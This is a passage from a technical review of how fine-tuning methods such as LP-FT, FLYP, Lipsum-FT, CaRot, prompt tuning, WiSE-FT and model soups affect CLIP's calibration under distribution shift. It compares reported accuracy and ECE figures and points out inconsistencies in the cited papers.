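The main comparison comes from Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, whose final version appeared in 2024. They fine-tuned CLIP on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a Vision Transformer called ViT-B/16 as the image network. They then tested it on five other collections with the same classes or some of them:

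- ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in the same way as the originals
- ImageNet-R, artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them
- ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches
- ObjectNet, objects photographed in unusual positions and settings

The comparison covers full fine-tuning, LP-FT and three methods designed for models like CLIP. FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's pretraining loss, Lipsum-FT penalises changes in the similarity between images and random texts, and CaRot adds self-distillation and another penalty to FLYP. The results on shifted data are averages over the five collections.

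| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE (points) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 68.33 | 5.70 | 58.39 | 7.36 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.53 | 8.84 | 57.50 | 21.86 |
| LP-FT | 82.47 | 5.05 | 59.92 | 14.68 |
| FLYP | 82.69 | 6.35 | 59.40 | 18.36 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.30 | 3.84 | 61.04 | 9.14 |
| CaRot | 83.13 | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by less than 1 point but almost tripled the ECE, so the model must have become much more confident without being right more often. Its mean confidence on the shifted images was about 79% if it was overconfident in every bin, while untuned CLIP's was at most 66%. ECE rose most on ImageNet-A, from 9.7 to 30.0 points, and on ObjectNet, from 7.8 to 27.5.

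No fine-tuned model has a lower average ECE than untuned CLIP on the shifted sets, although CaRot comes within about half a point and is better on ImageNet-V2 and the sketches. Untuned CLIP has one advantage in this comparison: it was never fitted to ImageNet, so for it the other five collections are not a departure from the fine-tuning data. (Averaging the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones, or fitting a temperature on ImageNet, reduces full fine-tuning's shifted ECE to between 12 and 13 points.)

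Oh and colleagues don't report how much their ImageNet results vary between runs, but *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) reports the same pattern in averages over five runs with the same image network. On the four shifted sets that both groups used, its ECE was 4.6 points for untuned CLIP, 13.4 after full fine-tuning and 6.4 with Lipsum-FT. The corresponding figures from Oh and colleagues are 7.3, 20.4 and 8.1. Full fine-tuning roughly triples the error in both cases, but the absolute levels are not comparable. For untuned CLIP on ImageNet itself, one group measured an ECE of 1.9 points and the other 5.7, with nearly the same accuracy. The gap could come from differences in the sentences used for the classes, the logit scale or the bins.

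The Lipsum-FT row in the table should also be read with caution. Its accuracies on ImageNet and the four shared sets match those of Nam and colleagues to the last printed digit, but its ECEs do not. Oh and colleagues may have copied the accuracies and measured ECE on their own model.

### LP-FT on other image networks

On ViT-B/16, LP-FT had a shifted ECE 7 points lower than full fine-tuning and was also more accurate, which seems to support the theory of feature distortion. Oh and colleagues did not get the same result when they repeated the experiment with two other versions of CLIP. One uses a ResNet-50, an older and weaker type of network, and the other uses a larger Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14. The table gives the average ECE on the five shifted sets, in points.

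| Image network | Untuned CLIP | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP | CaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7.36 | 21.86 | 14.68 | 18.36 | 7.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.55 | 28.04 | 32.74 | 21.27 | 17.14 |
| ViT-L/14, main results | 7.11 | 20.36 | 25.21 | 14.70 | 7.37 |
| ViT-L/14, appendix | 7.11 | 25.21 | 20.36 | 14.70 | 7.37 |

On ResNet-50, LP-FT's calibration error was almost 5 points higher than full fine-tuning's. The two methods had nearly equal accuracy (41.6% and 42.0%), so LP-FT must have been more confident. Tomihari and Sato found that probing enlarges the head in RoBERTa. The same effect could explain the higher confidence here, but Oh and colleagues did not measure the head's size.

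The main results show the same reversal on ViT-L/14. However, the detailed results in the appendix contain the same numbers with the labels of the two methods swapped, for accuracy as well as ECE. One of the two must be a mistake, and the paper offers no way to tell which. The case against LP-FT therefore rests on ResNet-50 alone. (CaRot's result on ResNet-50 has a problem too. The detailed figures average 21.1 points instead of 17.1, probably because one number was entered twice. If 21.1 is right, CaRot had no advantage over FLYP on this network.)

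The success of LP-FT on ViT-B/16 is also hard to interpret, because it differed from full fine-tuning in more than the probing stage. Full fine-tuning started from the text-derived head, which already classifies 68% of ImageNet correctly, and trained the image network for ten epochs. LP-FT started from a random head, probed for five epochs and then trained the whole model for five, so its features had half as much time to change. More training generally does harm under shift. When Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs for more steps or at a higher learning rate, accuracy on other styles of image fell. LP-FT's ECE was also 3.8 points lower on ImageNet itself, which could simply mean that five epochs made the model less confident than ten.

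The comparison also does not test the theory of Kumar and colleagues very directly, because CLIP's text-derived head is already a good starting point, so probing has less to add. A fair test would train the image network for the same length of time in both cases and start the probe from the text-derived head.

The accuracies are also uncertain. A second comparison in the same paper leaves out ObjectNet and gives LP-FT an average of 59.4% on the other four shifted sets, while the figures from the main comparison average 61.3% on those four. The lower average reduces LP-FT's lead over full fine-tuning from 2.6 points to 0.6. The numbers presumably come from two different runs, and it is unclear whether the ECE of 14.68 points would hold for both.

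### FLYP: fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

FLYP is short for "finetune like you pretrain" and dates from 2023. It has no separate head. For each training image, one writes a caption by putting its class name into one of 80 sentence templates, chosen at random. Both networks then continue training with the contrastive loss. For image $i$ in a batch, the first half of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

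where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ on the logit scale. The second half runs over the images for each caption in the same way. After training, the updated text network produces the head from the class names.

FLYP had a lower shifted ECE than full fine-tuning on all three image networks, whichever labels are right for ViT-L/14. It improves calibration more reliably than LP-FT, but only modestly, and on ViT-B/16 its ECE of 18.4 points is still two and a half times that of untuned CLIP. Although FLYP uses the pretraining loss, the captions come from 1,000 class names and the model sees the same images ten times, unlike in pretraining. The model can also still lower the loss by becoming more confident about images it already matches correctly.

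The loss may not account for all of the improvement either, because Oh and colleagues trained FLYP at a third of the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, and FLYP also updates the text network.

### Lipsum-FT: holding on to the link between images and texts

Nam and colleagues first checked whether feature distortion explains the losses of fine-tuned CLIP. They trained it on the photographs in DomainNet and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. The features of these other images moved further than those of the photographs, the opposite of what is predicted by the linear model. Kumar and colleagues had found a small difference in the predicted direction with a ResNet-50, so the pattern seems to be reversed at least for CLIP's transformers.

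They proposed instead that fine-tuning breaks the connection between the image network and the text network. To measure this, they generated 10,000 random strings of eight word pieces, without any meaning, and recorded how much the similarity between images and these strings changed during fine-tuning. Models with a larger change tended to lose more of their accuracy under shift. Lipsum-FT, named after the dummy text that printers use, adds this change to the training loss as a penalty. With $M$ random texts and their vectors $t_1, \dots, t_M$, the penalty for an image $x$ is

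$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(t_m^\top g(x) - t_m^\top g_0(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $g_0(x)$ is the image's feature vector in the original CLIP and $g(x)$ the current one.

The text network stays frozen, so each term equals $(t_m^\top (g(x) - g_0(x)))^2$. The penalty therefore depends on the direction in which the features move. It is high for movement along directions in which texts differ and zero for movement perpendicular to all text vectors. Full fine-tuning could in principle increase confidence by stretching the features towards the class vectors, and Lipsum-FT strongly penalizes this movement.

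Nam and colleagues compared their method with other methods that keep a model close to the original CLIP. The table shows some of their ImageNet results, and its last two columns give averages over ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch. CAR-FT is an earlier method that preserves CLIP's predictions about an image's context, such as whether it is a photo or a drawing.

| Method | What stays close to the original | ImageNet ECE (points) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (points) |
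|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | everything | 1.9 | 59.3 | 4.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | nothing | 3.4 | 57.1 | 13.4 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | weights | 3.3 | 57.3 | 13.1 |
| CAR-FT | probabilities of contexts | 2.6 | 59.4 | 11.2 |
| Distillation from CLIP | model outputs | 0.7 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| Lipsum-FT | similarity to random texts | 0.8 | 62.7 | 6.4 |

Decay towards the pretrained weights barely helped here, although it had worked well for RoBERTa on MNLI. The decay may have been too weak, as it apparently was on SWAG. The methods that constrain outputs did better, and distillation from the original model had also given the best result for RoBERTa on the Twitter data. Preserving some of the original model's outputs seems to matter more than keeping the weights close to their original values.

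The models fine-tuned with distillation and Lipsum-FT were also the best calibrated on ImageNet itself, whereas LoRA had raised RoBERTa's in-distribution ECE on SWAG. Lowering confidence uniformly by enough to correct calibration on the shifted datasets would have made these models underconfident on ImageNet.

However, Lipsum-FT's lower ECE does not always come from lower confidence. On ImageNet-A, its ECE was 11.2 points lower than that of full fine-tuning and its accuracy was 10.7 points higher (49.9% against 39.2%), so higher accuracy at the same level of confidence can explain almost all of the improvement in ECE. On the sketches, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points while ECE fell by 7.1, so confidence must have fallen as well.

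The results on DomainNet were similar. Average ECE on the four other styles was 4.4 points before fine-tuning, 15.8 after full fine-tuning and 8.1 after Lipsum-FT.

### The bound behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues based their method, CaRot, on a theorem that a classifier's calibration error on shifted data is at most the sum of four terms. The first is the classifier's calibration error on in-distribution data. The second is the number of features divided by the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. The third is the error of the best single classifier for both kinds of data, and the fourth shrinks as the sample grows. Fine-tuning can influence the first two using in-distribution data alone.

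The smallest singular value measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. It is close to zero if two features agree on nearly every training image. Two classifiers that weight these features differently then make the same predictions in-distribution. On shifted data the two features may disagree, in which case the classifiers will too, and the training data can't be used to tell which classifier is right. This is less likely to happen when the features are more varied.

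The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It covers tasks with two classes and classifiers that add up separate functions of each feature. Each feature's own distribution must stay the same after the shift, so only the relations between features may change. Every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian. The proof also assumes that the calibration error is larger on the shifted data than on the original data.

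Oh and colleagues call the bound quite loose, and it is too loose to guarantee anything. The calibration error in the theorem is an average squared difference between numbers from 0 to 1, so it can never exceed 1. But the theorem rescales every feature to a variance of 1, so the smallest singular value cannot exceed 1. This makes the second term of the bound at least as large as the number of features, which is in the hundreds for CLIP.

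To check whether the two terms could still be useful guides in practice, Oh and colleagues trained 111 small networks on artificial data in which some features stop being informative after the shift. Networks with a low in-distribution ECE and a large smallest singular value tended to be better calibrated on the shifted data. Controlling both terms reduced the lowest ECE on the shifted data from 24.8 points to 16.0.

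### What makes CaRot work

CaRot adds one component to FLYP for each of the two terms. The first is a penalty that pushes the columns of the image network's last weight matrix to be perpendicular to each other and of length one, which should keep the features varied. The second, for in-distribution calibration, is self-distillation, which trains the model on the probabilities from a second copy of itself, the teacher, as well as on the captions.

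The teacher starts as the original CLIP. After every 500 training steps, its weights $\psi$ move a little towards the current weights $\theta$ of the model in training:

$$\psi \leftarrow \alpha\psi + (1-\alpha)\theta.$$

With $\alpha$ at most 0.9 and about 50 updates in total, the original weights make up less than 1% of the teacher by the end of the run. The teacher is a delayed and smoothed version of the model, and for most of the training it is no longer close to the original CLIP. If the teacher gives the right caption a probability of 85% and a similar one 10%, the loss penalizes the model being trained for giving the right caption 99%. Label smoothing has a comparable effect, but it softens the target equally for every image, while a teacher can soften it more for difficult ones.

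Oh and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with every combination of the components.

| Loss | Perpendicular weights | Self-distillation | ImageNet ECE (points) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | no | 8.84 | 57.50 | 21.86 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 8.74 | 59.10 | 20.51 |
| Cross-entropy | no | yes | 6.01 | 60.73 | 16.98 |
| Cross-entropy | yes | yes | 6.34 | 60.11 | 17.62 |
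| Contrastive | no | no | 6.35 | 59.40 | 18.36 |
| Contrastive | yes | no | 6.51 | 59.51 | 18.03 |
| Contrastive | no | yes | 5.23 | 62.28 | 7.72 |
| Contrastive | yes | yes | 4.70 | 62.55 | 7.91 |

Self-distillation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration, but only when combined with the contrastive loss. It reduces the shifted ECE from 18.36 points to 7.72 with that loss, and from 21.86 to 16.98 with cross-entropy. Oh and colleagues do not explain why the two reinforce each other. One possible reason is that the contrastive version also trains the text network, so the teacher's probabilities constrain both the image and text vectors and keep them aligned.

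On ImageNet, CaRot's orthogonality penalty, which comes from the more original half of the theorem, contributes almost nothing to calibration. Adding it to self-distillation slightly raises ECE under distribution shift. A variant that directly increases the smallest singular value reached 7.70 points, practically the same as self-distillation without any such penalty.

Self-distillation may work partly because it lowers the model's confidence overall. When Oh and colleagues increased its weight in the loss, the ECE on shifted data fell steadily and then levelled off, while the ECE on ImageNet fell and then rose.

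| Weight of self-distillation | ImageNet ECE (points) | Shifted ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.51 | 18.03 |
| 0.5 | 4.82 | 13.77 |
| 1.0 | 3.88 | 9.97 |
| 1.5 | 4.70 | 7.91 |
| 2.0 | 6.34 | 7.81 |

This would be expected if the model went from overconfident to underconfident on ImageNet but remained overconfident on harder images. Results on the individual shifted sets support this explanation. On ImageNet-R, where the model is most accurate, ECE rose from 4.1 points at a weight of 1.0 to 7.9 at 2.0. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy is about 51%, ECE kept falling, from 16.4 to 10.3.

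The choice of weight also affects the ranking of the methods. Oh and colleagues picked 1.5 because of its effect on the smallest singular value. The weight with the lowest ECE on ImageNet is 1.0, which gives an ECE of 10.0 points under distribution shift, slightly worse than Lipsum-FT.

Label smoothing and self-distillation both gave an ECE of about 4.7 points on ImageNet, but on the shifted sets label smoothing gave 12.6 and self-distillation 7.9. Self-distillation also raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 3 points, which label smoothing did not, so it did more than change confidence. Its lower ECE there could still be the result of lowering confidence further, if the smoothed model was overconfident on ImageNet and the self-distilled one underconfident. If both were overconfident on ImageNet, a uniform reduction in confidence could hardly explain the difference. The signed gaps between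 confidence and accuracy would show which was the case.

### CLIP after light tuning

Much of the work on CLIP's calibration in 2025 and 2026 concerns prompt tuning, which freezes both the image and text networks and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors. CoOp (2022) does this for the text network, and MaPLe (2023) also adds trainable vectors to the image network. People usually train these vectors on 16 images per class from half of a dataset's classes, or 8,000 images for ImageNet.

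Calibration under shift may not suffer at all with so little training. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) report in *M-PFT* that CLIP's average ECE on variants of ImageNet is 3.9 or 4.0 points before tuning, depending on the set of classes, and about 3.0 after tuning with MaPLe. Their own method, which pushes the text vectors of different classes apart while keeping each near its original position, lowers this to 2.0.

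These averages make the tuned model look better calibrated on shifted data than it is. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the same MaPLe results for each dataset, and they average 3.0 only if one counts ImageNet itself as one of the shifted sets. On the other four, MaPLe's ECE ranges from 2.5 to 3.9 points and averages 3.2. Sharifdeen and colleagues reduced this average to 2.8 with a loss that evens out the margins between classes and preserves the overall spread of the text vectors, but they give no result for untuned CLIP on these sets.

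A more serious problem is that the tuned and untuned models probably faced different tasks. Ahamed and colleagues report the same accuracy, 60.5%, for untuned CLIP on both halves of the classes. This is close to 61.2%, the average of Oh and colleagues' results on the same five datasets with all classes. MaPLe's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 68.3%, about 18 points above untuned CLIP's in Oh and colleagues' tests, far more than one would expect from a few trained vectors. The tuned model most likely had fewer classes to choose from, which makes the task easier and can also change ECE.

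*Shift-Aware Calibration*, first posted in January 2025, reports an average ECE of 4.2 points for five prompt-tuning methods on images from new domains, with a range from 4.0 to 4.5. There is again no figure for untuned CLIP, but Nam and colleagues' results for ImageNet and four of its variants average 4.0. Together, the three papers make it plausible that prompt tuning leaves CLIP's calibration under shift roughly unchanged, though none of them shows this cleanly.

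*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* reduced the average to 3.3 points without further training or labels. For each image, it takes the average absolute change $z$ in the similarities to the classes since before tuning, and multiplies the tuned model's logits by

$$\gamma = 1.10\, e^{-15z}.$$

If an image's similarities have changed by 0.006 on average, its confidence stays the same. If they have changed by 0.02, the factor is 0.81, which lowers a two-class confidence of 88% to 84%. If they have hardly changed, the factor is slightly above 1 and confidence rises. The method assumes that the more tuning has changed the prediction for an image, the less trustworthy the new confidence is. An optional refinement squares some of the factors to strengthen the correction. On unseen classes, much of the gain comes from this refinement, and the basic version made calibration worse for one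 of the five tuning methods.

Light tuning does not guarantee good calibration on new classes. Ahamed and colleagues measured an average ECE of 12.6 points for CoOp on the half of the classes in each of ten datasets that it had not trained on, compared with 4.7 for untuned CLIP. MaPLe's was 6.2, and some newer methods were better calibrated than the untuned model. Keeping the text vectors close to their original positions reduced MaPLe's ECE to 4.3, while only pushing them apart raised it to 6.8.

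It is unclear whether the frozen weights explain the low ECE of prompt-tuned models on shifted images, because the amount of training data also differed. The prompt-tuned models trained on 8,000 images, whereas the fully fine-tuned models in the earlier experiments trained for ten epochs on about 1.3 million. None of these papers fully fine-tunes CLIP on the smaller set. Ahamed and colleagues varied the number of training images per class from 4 to 32, and with ordinary prompt tuning, ECE on unseen classes rose at the higher numbers, even though training still changed only the same few vectors.

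## Averaging weights: interpolation with the pretrained model and model soups

Prompt tuning keeps a model close to its pretrained state by limiting what training can change, whereas weight averaging adjusts the weights after full fine-tuning. WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, and a model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. Both produce a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the averaged models. Both can raise accuracy on shifted data, but the evidence for better calibration is much stronger for WiSE-FT.

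### Interpolating between CLIP and its fine-tuned version

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* describes WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, starting from the zero-shot head, and then averages all the weights before and after fine-tuning, including those of the head, as $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (untuned CLIP, with weights $\theta_0$) to 1 (the fine-tuned model, with weights $\theta_1$). The table gives accuracy results from 2021 for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image network, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The results on shifted data are averages over the same five datasets that Oh and colleagues later used.

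| $\alpha$ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

The halfway average is more accurate than both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Averaging can help even when the pretrained model is poor at the task. On a set of satellite images, untuned CLIP was only 24% accurate in the worst region of the shifted test data. The fine-tuned model was 46.0% accurate there, and averaging the two raised this to 49.5%.

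### Why the straight path keeps its accuracy

This is surprising, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from random starting weights usually gives a network no more accurate than an untrained one. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the pretrained one and usually stays near it. Earlier work had found that the error stays low along the straight line in weight space between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. In the WiSE-FT experiments, something similar was true between the pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least the weighted mean of the accuracies at the two ends. Halfway along the line, that mean would be 74.8% on ImageNet, but the actual accuracy was 81.7%.

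Part of the explanation is that weight averaging can amount to averaging the two models' logits. If the logits $f(x,\theta)$ for an image $x$ change linearly with the weights $\theta$ along the path, then

$$f\bigl(x,(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1\bigr) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x,\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(x,\theta_1).$$

This holds exactly when fine-tuning changes only the head, because the logits are then the frozen features multiplied by the head's weights. It holds approximately when full fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a linear approximation of the network is still good. In the experiments with full fine-tuning, averaging weights and averaging logits both improved accuracy under shift, but their results differed. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* leaves the exact shape of the error along the path as an open problem.

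Averaging logits helps when the two models make different mistakes and the better one has the larger margin, meaning the gap between its largest and second-largest logits. To test this, the researchers compared untuned CLIP with a version in which they had trained only the head. The tuned version had the larger margin on ImageNet, but the untuned model had the larger margin on the shifted sets. When the two models disagreed on a shifted image, averaging usually gave the untuned model's prediction, except on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet.

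The paper does not report ECE, and these margins are the closest it comes to measuring calibration. They come from models with a trained head on frozen features, whereas Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image network, so the margins may not contradict the finding that fine-tuning makes CLIP far more confident under shift, although they seem to. With up to 1,000 classes, the margin alone also does not determine confidence, which depends on all the other logits too.

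### Choosing the coefficient without shifted data

Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires no further training, so the search takes little compute. But without labelled data from the new source, one cannot tell which value works best there. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* recommends 0.5, which came within half a percentage point of the best possible average accuracy on the shifted sets for two sizes of CLIP.

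Interpolating with $\alpha = 0.5$ works less well for some other models. BASIC-L, a larger model of the same kind as CLIP, averaged 84.1% accuracy on the shifted datasets without fine-tuning and 83.4% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The best values were between 0.1 and 0.2, which gave 85.0%. For a large Vision Transformer pretrained on labelled images, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave ImageNet accuracy 2.5 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did.

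Another option is to pick the value with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the fine-tuning source. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* does this for CLIP on Camelyon, a set of tissue images, choosing between 0, 0.5 and 1. With finer steps, this rule would tend to pick a value that is too high for shifted data. In the ViT-B/16 results, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% for values from 0.65 to 0.75, where shifted accuracy is 2.1 to 3.7 points below its peak. The problem is worse for learning rates. Two fine-tuning runs whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart under shift.

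### What interpolation does to calibration

Oh and colleagues provide the missing ECE measurements. They averaged the weights of each of their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models with those of untuned CLIP, and report choosing the coefficient that gave the lowest ImageNet ECE for each method.

| Method | Shifted accuracy before and after averaging (%) | ImageNet ECE before and after (points) | Shifted ECE before and after (points) |
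|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 57.50 → 62.36 | 8.84 → 7.14 | 21.86 → 12.09 |
| LP-FT | 59.92 → 61.63 | 5.05 → 5.10 | 14.68 → 13.95 |
| FLYP | 59.40 → 63.42 | 6.35 → 7.73 | 18.36 → 15.30 |
| CaRot | 62.55 → 63.81 | 4.70 → 4.27 | 7.91 → 7.91 |
| Untuned CLIP | 58.39 | 5.70 | 7.36 |

Averaging nearly halves the shifted ECE of full fine-tuning, and higher accuracy can account for only part of that. ECE falls on all five shifted sets, with the largest drop on ImageNet-A, from 30.0 points to 15.1. The other methods improve much less with averaging. None of the averaged models has a shifted ECE as low as untuned CLIP's 7.36 points, although all are more accurate than CLIP under shift.

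For LP-FT, temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on ImageNet gave a considerably lower shifted ECE than weight averaging (9.8 points compared with 13.95). For full fine-tuning, the two methods gave about the same shifted ECE (12.6 and 12.1 points), but only weight averaging raised accuracy.

Oh and colleagues don't report the coefficients they used, and their results do not fit their stated rule of choosing the coefficient with the lowest ImageNet ECE. Untuned CLIP, which is one end of every interpolation path, has an ImageNet ECE of 5.70 points. A search for the lowest ECE should therefore never end at 7.14 or 7.73 points, unless it left out part of the path. For FLYP, the chosen average is worse calibrated on ImageNet than both of the models it combines. The table therefore shows what averaging achieved at unknown coefficients, and other coefficients might have given lower errors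 on the shifted sets. It does not show how well one can choose $\alpha$ by in-distribution calibration.

LP-FT's small gain also suggests a weakness in the rule. LP-FT was already fairly well calibrated on ImageNet, so in-distribution ECE gave little reason to mix in much of the pretrained model, even though LP-FT was badly overconfident on the shifted images.

### How averaging changes confidence

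A two-class example shows why interpolation can lower confidence and why the result depends on whether one averages logits or probabilities. Suppose a fine-tuned model favours class A by a logit difference of 6 on each of three images. A second model has differences of 6, 1 and −4, so it favours A strongly on the first image and weakly on the second, and favours class B on the third. The table compares the two ways of averaging these models' outputs.

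| Logit differences | Average logit difference | Confidence from averaged logits | Confidence from averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 6 and 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 6 and −4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

When the second model predicts the same class with high confidence, averaging either probabilities or logits leaves the confidence unchanged. When it has low confidence, averaging probabilities lowers the result to 0.86, but averaging logits still gives 0.97, because probabilities flatten out near 1 and halving a large logit difference has little effect on them. Averaging logits lowers the confidence to 0.73 only when the second model predicts a different class.

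If the second model had a logit difference of 0 on every image, averaging the logits would be the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. Averaging with a real pretrained model is more like using a separate temperature for each image. Confidence stays high where the two models agree and falls elsewhere.

This fits the results for CLIP. Untuned CLIP was much less confident on the shifted sets than the fully fine-tuned model, so averaging the two models' weights should lower confidence. CaRot's confidence was already much closer to untuned CLIP's, and averaging did not change its ECE on those sets.

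Averaging logits can also raise confidence, however. Suppose one model gives dog and wolf a probability of 0.49 each and cat 0.02, while another gives dog and cat 0.49 each and wolf 0.02. Averaging their logits gives dog a probability of 0.71, higher than in either model, because wolf and cat each have a low probability in one of the models. This may happen often on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

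### Soups of fine-tuned models

People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the run with the best validation accuracy and throw the others away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the weights of these runs instead:

$$\theta_{\text{soup}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

A uniform soup averages the weights of every run. A greedy soup starts with the run that has the highest validation accuracy, then tries the others in descending order and keeps each one only if adding it to the average does not lower validation accuracy.

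They fine-tuned CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image network on ImageNet 72 times, varying the learning rate, data augmentation, label smoothing and other settings. The best single model was 80.4% accurate on ImageNet and 47.8% on the five shifted sets. The greedy soup, which kept five models, reached 81.0% and 50.8%. The uniform soup was slightly less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet (80.0%) but the most accurate of the three on the shifted sets (51.5%). An ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their logits, was about as accurate as the greedy soup but takes many times the computation.

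Soups fail when the models' weights are so far apart that performance drops along the straight line between them. With CLIP this happened mainly at high learning rates, and the greedy procedure left those models out. The problem was worse for text classifiers. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT and T5 language models on four tasks, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 1,000. On a test of grammatical judgement, scored from −100 to 100, the best single run of the largest T5 model scored 61.7 and the uniform soup scored 0. Greedy soups improved on the best run in half of the 20 combinations of model and task, usually by less than a point. These experiments measured task performance but did not measure calibration.

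The calibration comparison used 20 copies of the same CLIP model, fine-tuned with identical settings except for the random seed, so differences in label smoothing or learning rate could not affect confidence. Both the uniform soup and the ensemble were more accurate than a single model, but only the ensemble was better calibrated.

This ensemble averaged logits, so its better calibration can't be explained in the usual way, by the fact that averaging probabilities lowers confidence more than averaging logits does. If the soup's logits had equaled the averaged logits, the soup would have had the same ECE as the ensemble. The soup's worse calibration must therefore come from the difference between averaging weights and averaging logits.

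A toy network can illustrate this difference. Suppose the logit difference on some image is the product of two weights, one in each layer. One fine-tuned model has the weights 2 and 3, which give 6, and another has 3 and −1, which give −3. Averaging these logit differences gives 1.5, or a confidence of 0.82. The soup averages the weights instead, to 2.5 and 1, which give 2.5, or a confidence of 0.92. The soup is therefore more confident than the averaged logits, even though the two models disagree on the image.

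Averaging a pretrained model with weights 1 and 1 with the model with weights 2 and 3 gives weights of 1.5 and 2. The resulting logit difference is 3, which is below the averaged logit difference of 3.5. In general, the product of the averaged weights equals the average of the products minus a quarter of $(v_1 - v_2)(b_1 - b_2)$, where $v$ and $b$ are the weights in the two layers. If fine-tuning enlarged both weights, mixing in the pretrained model lowers confidence slightly more than averaging logits would. For two fine-tuned models, the subtracted term can be positive or negative, so the toy network does not prove that soups are generally more confident than ensembles.

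The two kinds of averaging also differ in which models they combine. Models that differ only in their random seed should all be about equally confident, and they probably agree on most images. Averaging them can lower confidence only on the images where they disagree, and a soup may lose part of that effect. Untuned CLIP is generally less confident than the fine-tuned model on shifted images, so adding it can lower confidence on many images that the two models classify the same way.

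Wortsman and colleagues also interpolated between a soup and the pretrained model, which further raised accuracy on the shifted sets. This would probably lower confidence as well, but they report only accuracy for the combination.

### A formula for the gap between soup and ensemble

To understand when a soup can match an ensemble, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for two models with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. It compares their losses, meaning the NLL after multiplying all logits by a number $\beta$, which is the inverse of a temperature:

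$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha - \mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}_\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}_\alpha \;+\; \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y}\bigl[\Delta f_Y(x)\bigr]\right).$$

A negative value favours the soup. The factor in front is 0 at both ends of the path, where the soup and the ensemble are the same model, and reaches its maximum of 1/8 halfway along.

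The second derivative measures how the soup's loss curves along the path. If the loss forms a valley between the two models, the second derivative is positive, and the minus sign in front of it makes the term favour the soup. This matches the intuition that a point inside a valley has lower loss than points on its slopes.

The variance term always favours the ensemble. $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the change in the logit of class $Y$ from one model to the other, and the variance is taken over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. With two classes, the variance equals $p(1-p)d^2$, where $p$ is the soup's confidence and $d$ is the gap between the two models' logit differences. When $d = 5$, the variance is 6.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.7 at $p = 0.97$. This term therefore gives the ensemble little advantage when the two models have similar logits or when the soup is confident.

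Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, so the loss forms a valley along the path even if the logits change linearly. The variance term is exactly the curvature from this source. The difference between the loss's total curvature and the variance term therefore reflects only nonlinear changes in the logits. It is zero when the logits change linearly, which agrees with the earlier result that averaging weights equals averaging logits in that case.

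The derivation assumes that the logits curve only moderately and at a roughly constant rate. Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with 11 mixing coefficients for each pair. Once they excluded the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the actual differences in loss and error rate.

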